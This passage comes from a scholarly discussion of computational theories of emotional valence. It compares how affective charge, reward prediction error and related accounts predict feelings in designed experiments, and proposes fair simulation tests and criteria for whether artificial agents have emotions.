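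A switch to a surprising but certain action can test whether valence follows δ or AC. In a game, the upper route pays £4 and the lower route £2. On 12 per cent of trials, a tone tells the participant to switch to the lower route, and both routes pay £2 more. She is certain what to do and always earns £4, so δ is zero. But if the model treats the tone as evidence about which route she is following, AC is −1.76 on those trials (with a γ of 1 and each pound worth one unit of log preference). The experimenter must commit to this model in advance, because AC would be zero if the tone changed G instead.

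The table shows how each theory predicts the participant feels. *Free Energy in a Circumplex Model of Emotion* defines valence as achieved minus expected preference, and the table applies this definition to a participant who has no preference about doors, coins or tones.

| Theory | Reaching the informative door | Both tickets lose £4 | Steady pain, once predicted | Switching routes for the same pay |
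|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling free energy | No difference, if both doors are equally expected | The same as when both gain £4 | Neutral | Negative, because the tone is rare |
| Progress compared with the expected rate | Better, if it speeds up her progress | Unclear | Negative until she stops expecting relief | Unclear |
| Affective charge | Better | Neutral | Neutral | Negative |
| Achieved minus expected preference | No difference | Neutral | Neutral | Neutral |
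| Reward prediction error | No difference | Negative | Neutral | Neutral |
| Reward prediction error with an information bonus | Better | Negative | Neutral | Neutral |
| Comparison with the other choice | No difference | Neutral | Neutral, if she couldn't avoid it | Negative |
| Amount of reward | No difference | Negative | Negative | Neutral |

No single experiment can distinguish AC from every alternative. δ with an information bonus can also explain the result for the informative door, and regret about the £6 she would have earned on the upper route can also explain the result for switching routes. Only AC predicts all the results in its row.

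Most people would probably feel bad about losing £4 and about being in steady pain, and affective charge (AC) alone can't explain this. To test a version of Hesp and colleagues' model in which pain also affects the valence state, researchers would have to specify in advance how much weight each kind of evidence gets.

The two entries marked "unclear" are a problem for the theory about expected progress, which Deane and colleagues also hold. Without a rule for which errors count and how the expected rate changes, either result could fit the theory.

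### A fair contest between artificial agents

Simulations can test whether a valence state helps an agent. *On the Minimal Theory of Consciousness* credits the valence level with improving the rat's performance after the food moves, but the comparison agent lacked both the valence level and the belief about where the food was. A fair test would vary these two features separately, using an active inference agent and a reward learner in four versions each, with or without the location belief and with or without the valence state.

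The active inference agent and the reward learner should have the same observations, memory and model of the maze. The reward learner should also get an information bonus and infer its own upper-level state from δ. Otherwise, the active inference agent might perform better only because its designer included more useful components.

Computing time needs a limit too. An agent that has four possible actions at each step and scores every sequence of them has 16 policies to score if it plans two steps ahead and 65,536 if it plans eight. Designers should get the same number of attempts to tune each agent, and the final tasks should be new to every agent.

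The experimenter could remove only the effect of valence by giving the rat's positive and negative states the same β, tuned to the task. The equivalent in Eldar and Niv's mood model, as *Navigating Uncertainty* describes it, is to set f to 1, so that mood no longer changes how large rewards seem.

Another useful control would be a rat given the γ values from a different rat's run, in the same order. It would be confident and doubtful as often as the other rat, but at times unrelated to its own successes and failures. If it did just as well as a rat that inferred its own valence, the benefit wouldn't come from that inference.

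The food should move once in some tasks and often in others. In a third kind, the food should stay put and the rat should occasionally get a random shock. A valence state might do harm there by making the rat doubt a good plan. The experimenter should compare food collected and shocks received over hundreds of runs.

If removing the valence state impaired an active inference agent and a reward learner equally, the state would be useful, but its benefit would not be specific to active inference. If removing it impaired only the active inference agent, the next step would be to test whether the reward learner had another mechanism that served the same function.

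### Why winning doesn't show emotion

A better score shows that a mechanism is useful, but not that it is an emotion. Many programs that train neural networks reduce the learning rate when progress stalls, which often improves the result, but hardly anyone thinks those programs are discouraged. Emotions can also make performance worse, as when a student panics in an exam and forgets what she knows, so an agent with emotions could score lower than one without them.

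The claim about artificial agents needs a separate test, in which people score each agent against architectural criteria. They should set the criteria and their weights before they see the agents. The simulated rat does best on representing its own state, while the reward learner with a similar state does slightly better on having an emotion directed at something. Anyone who chose the weights afterwards could give either agent the higher overall score.

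Each criterion also needs a measurement. For persistence, scorers could count the trials until a shock's effect on the agent's state falls by half. For control, they could reset the state halfway through a task and see whether the agent's attention, learning and choices change. They should work from descriptions that call the state "variable 7" instead of "valence", so that the label can't influence them.

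An experiment can show whether an agent meets a criterion for emotion, but not whether the criterion is right. Researchers can at least test the criteria on easier cases before scoring disputed agents, and should revise them if a thermostat passes or a frightened dog fails.
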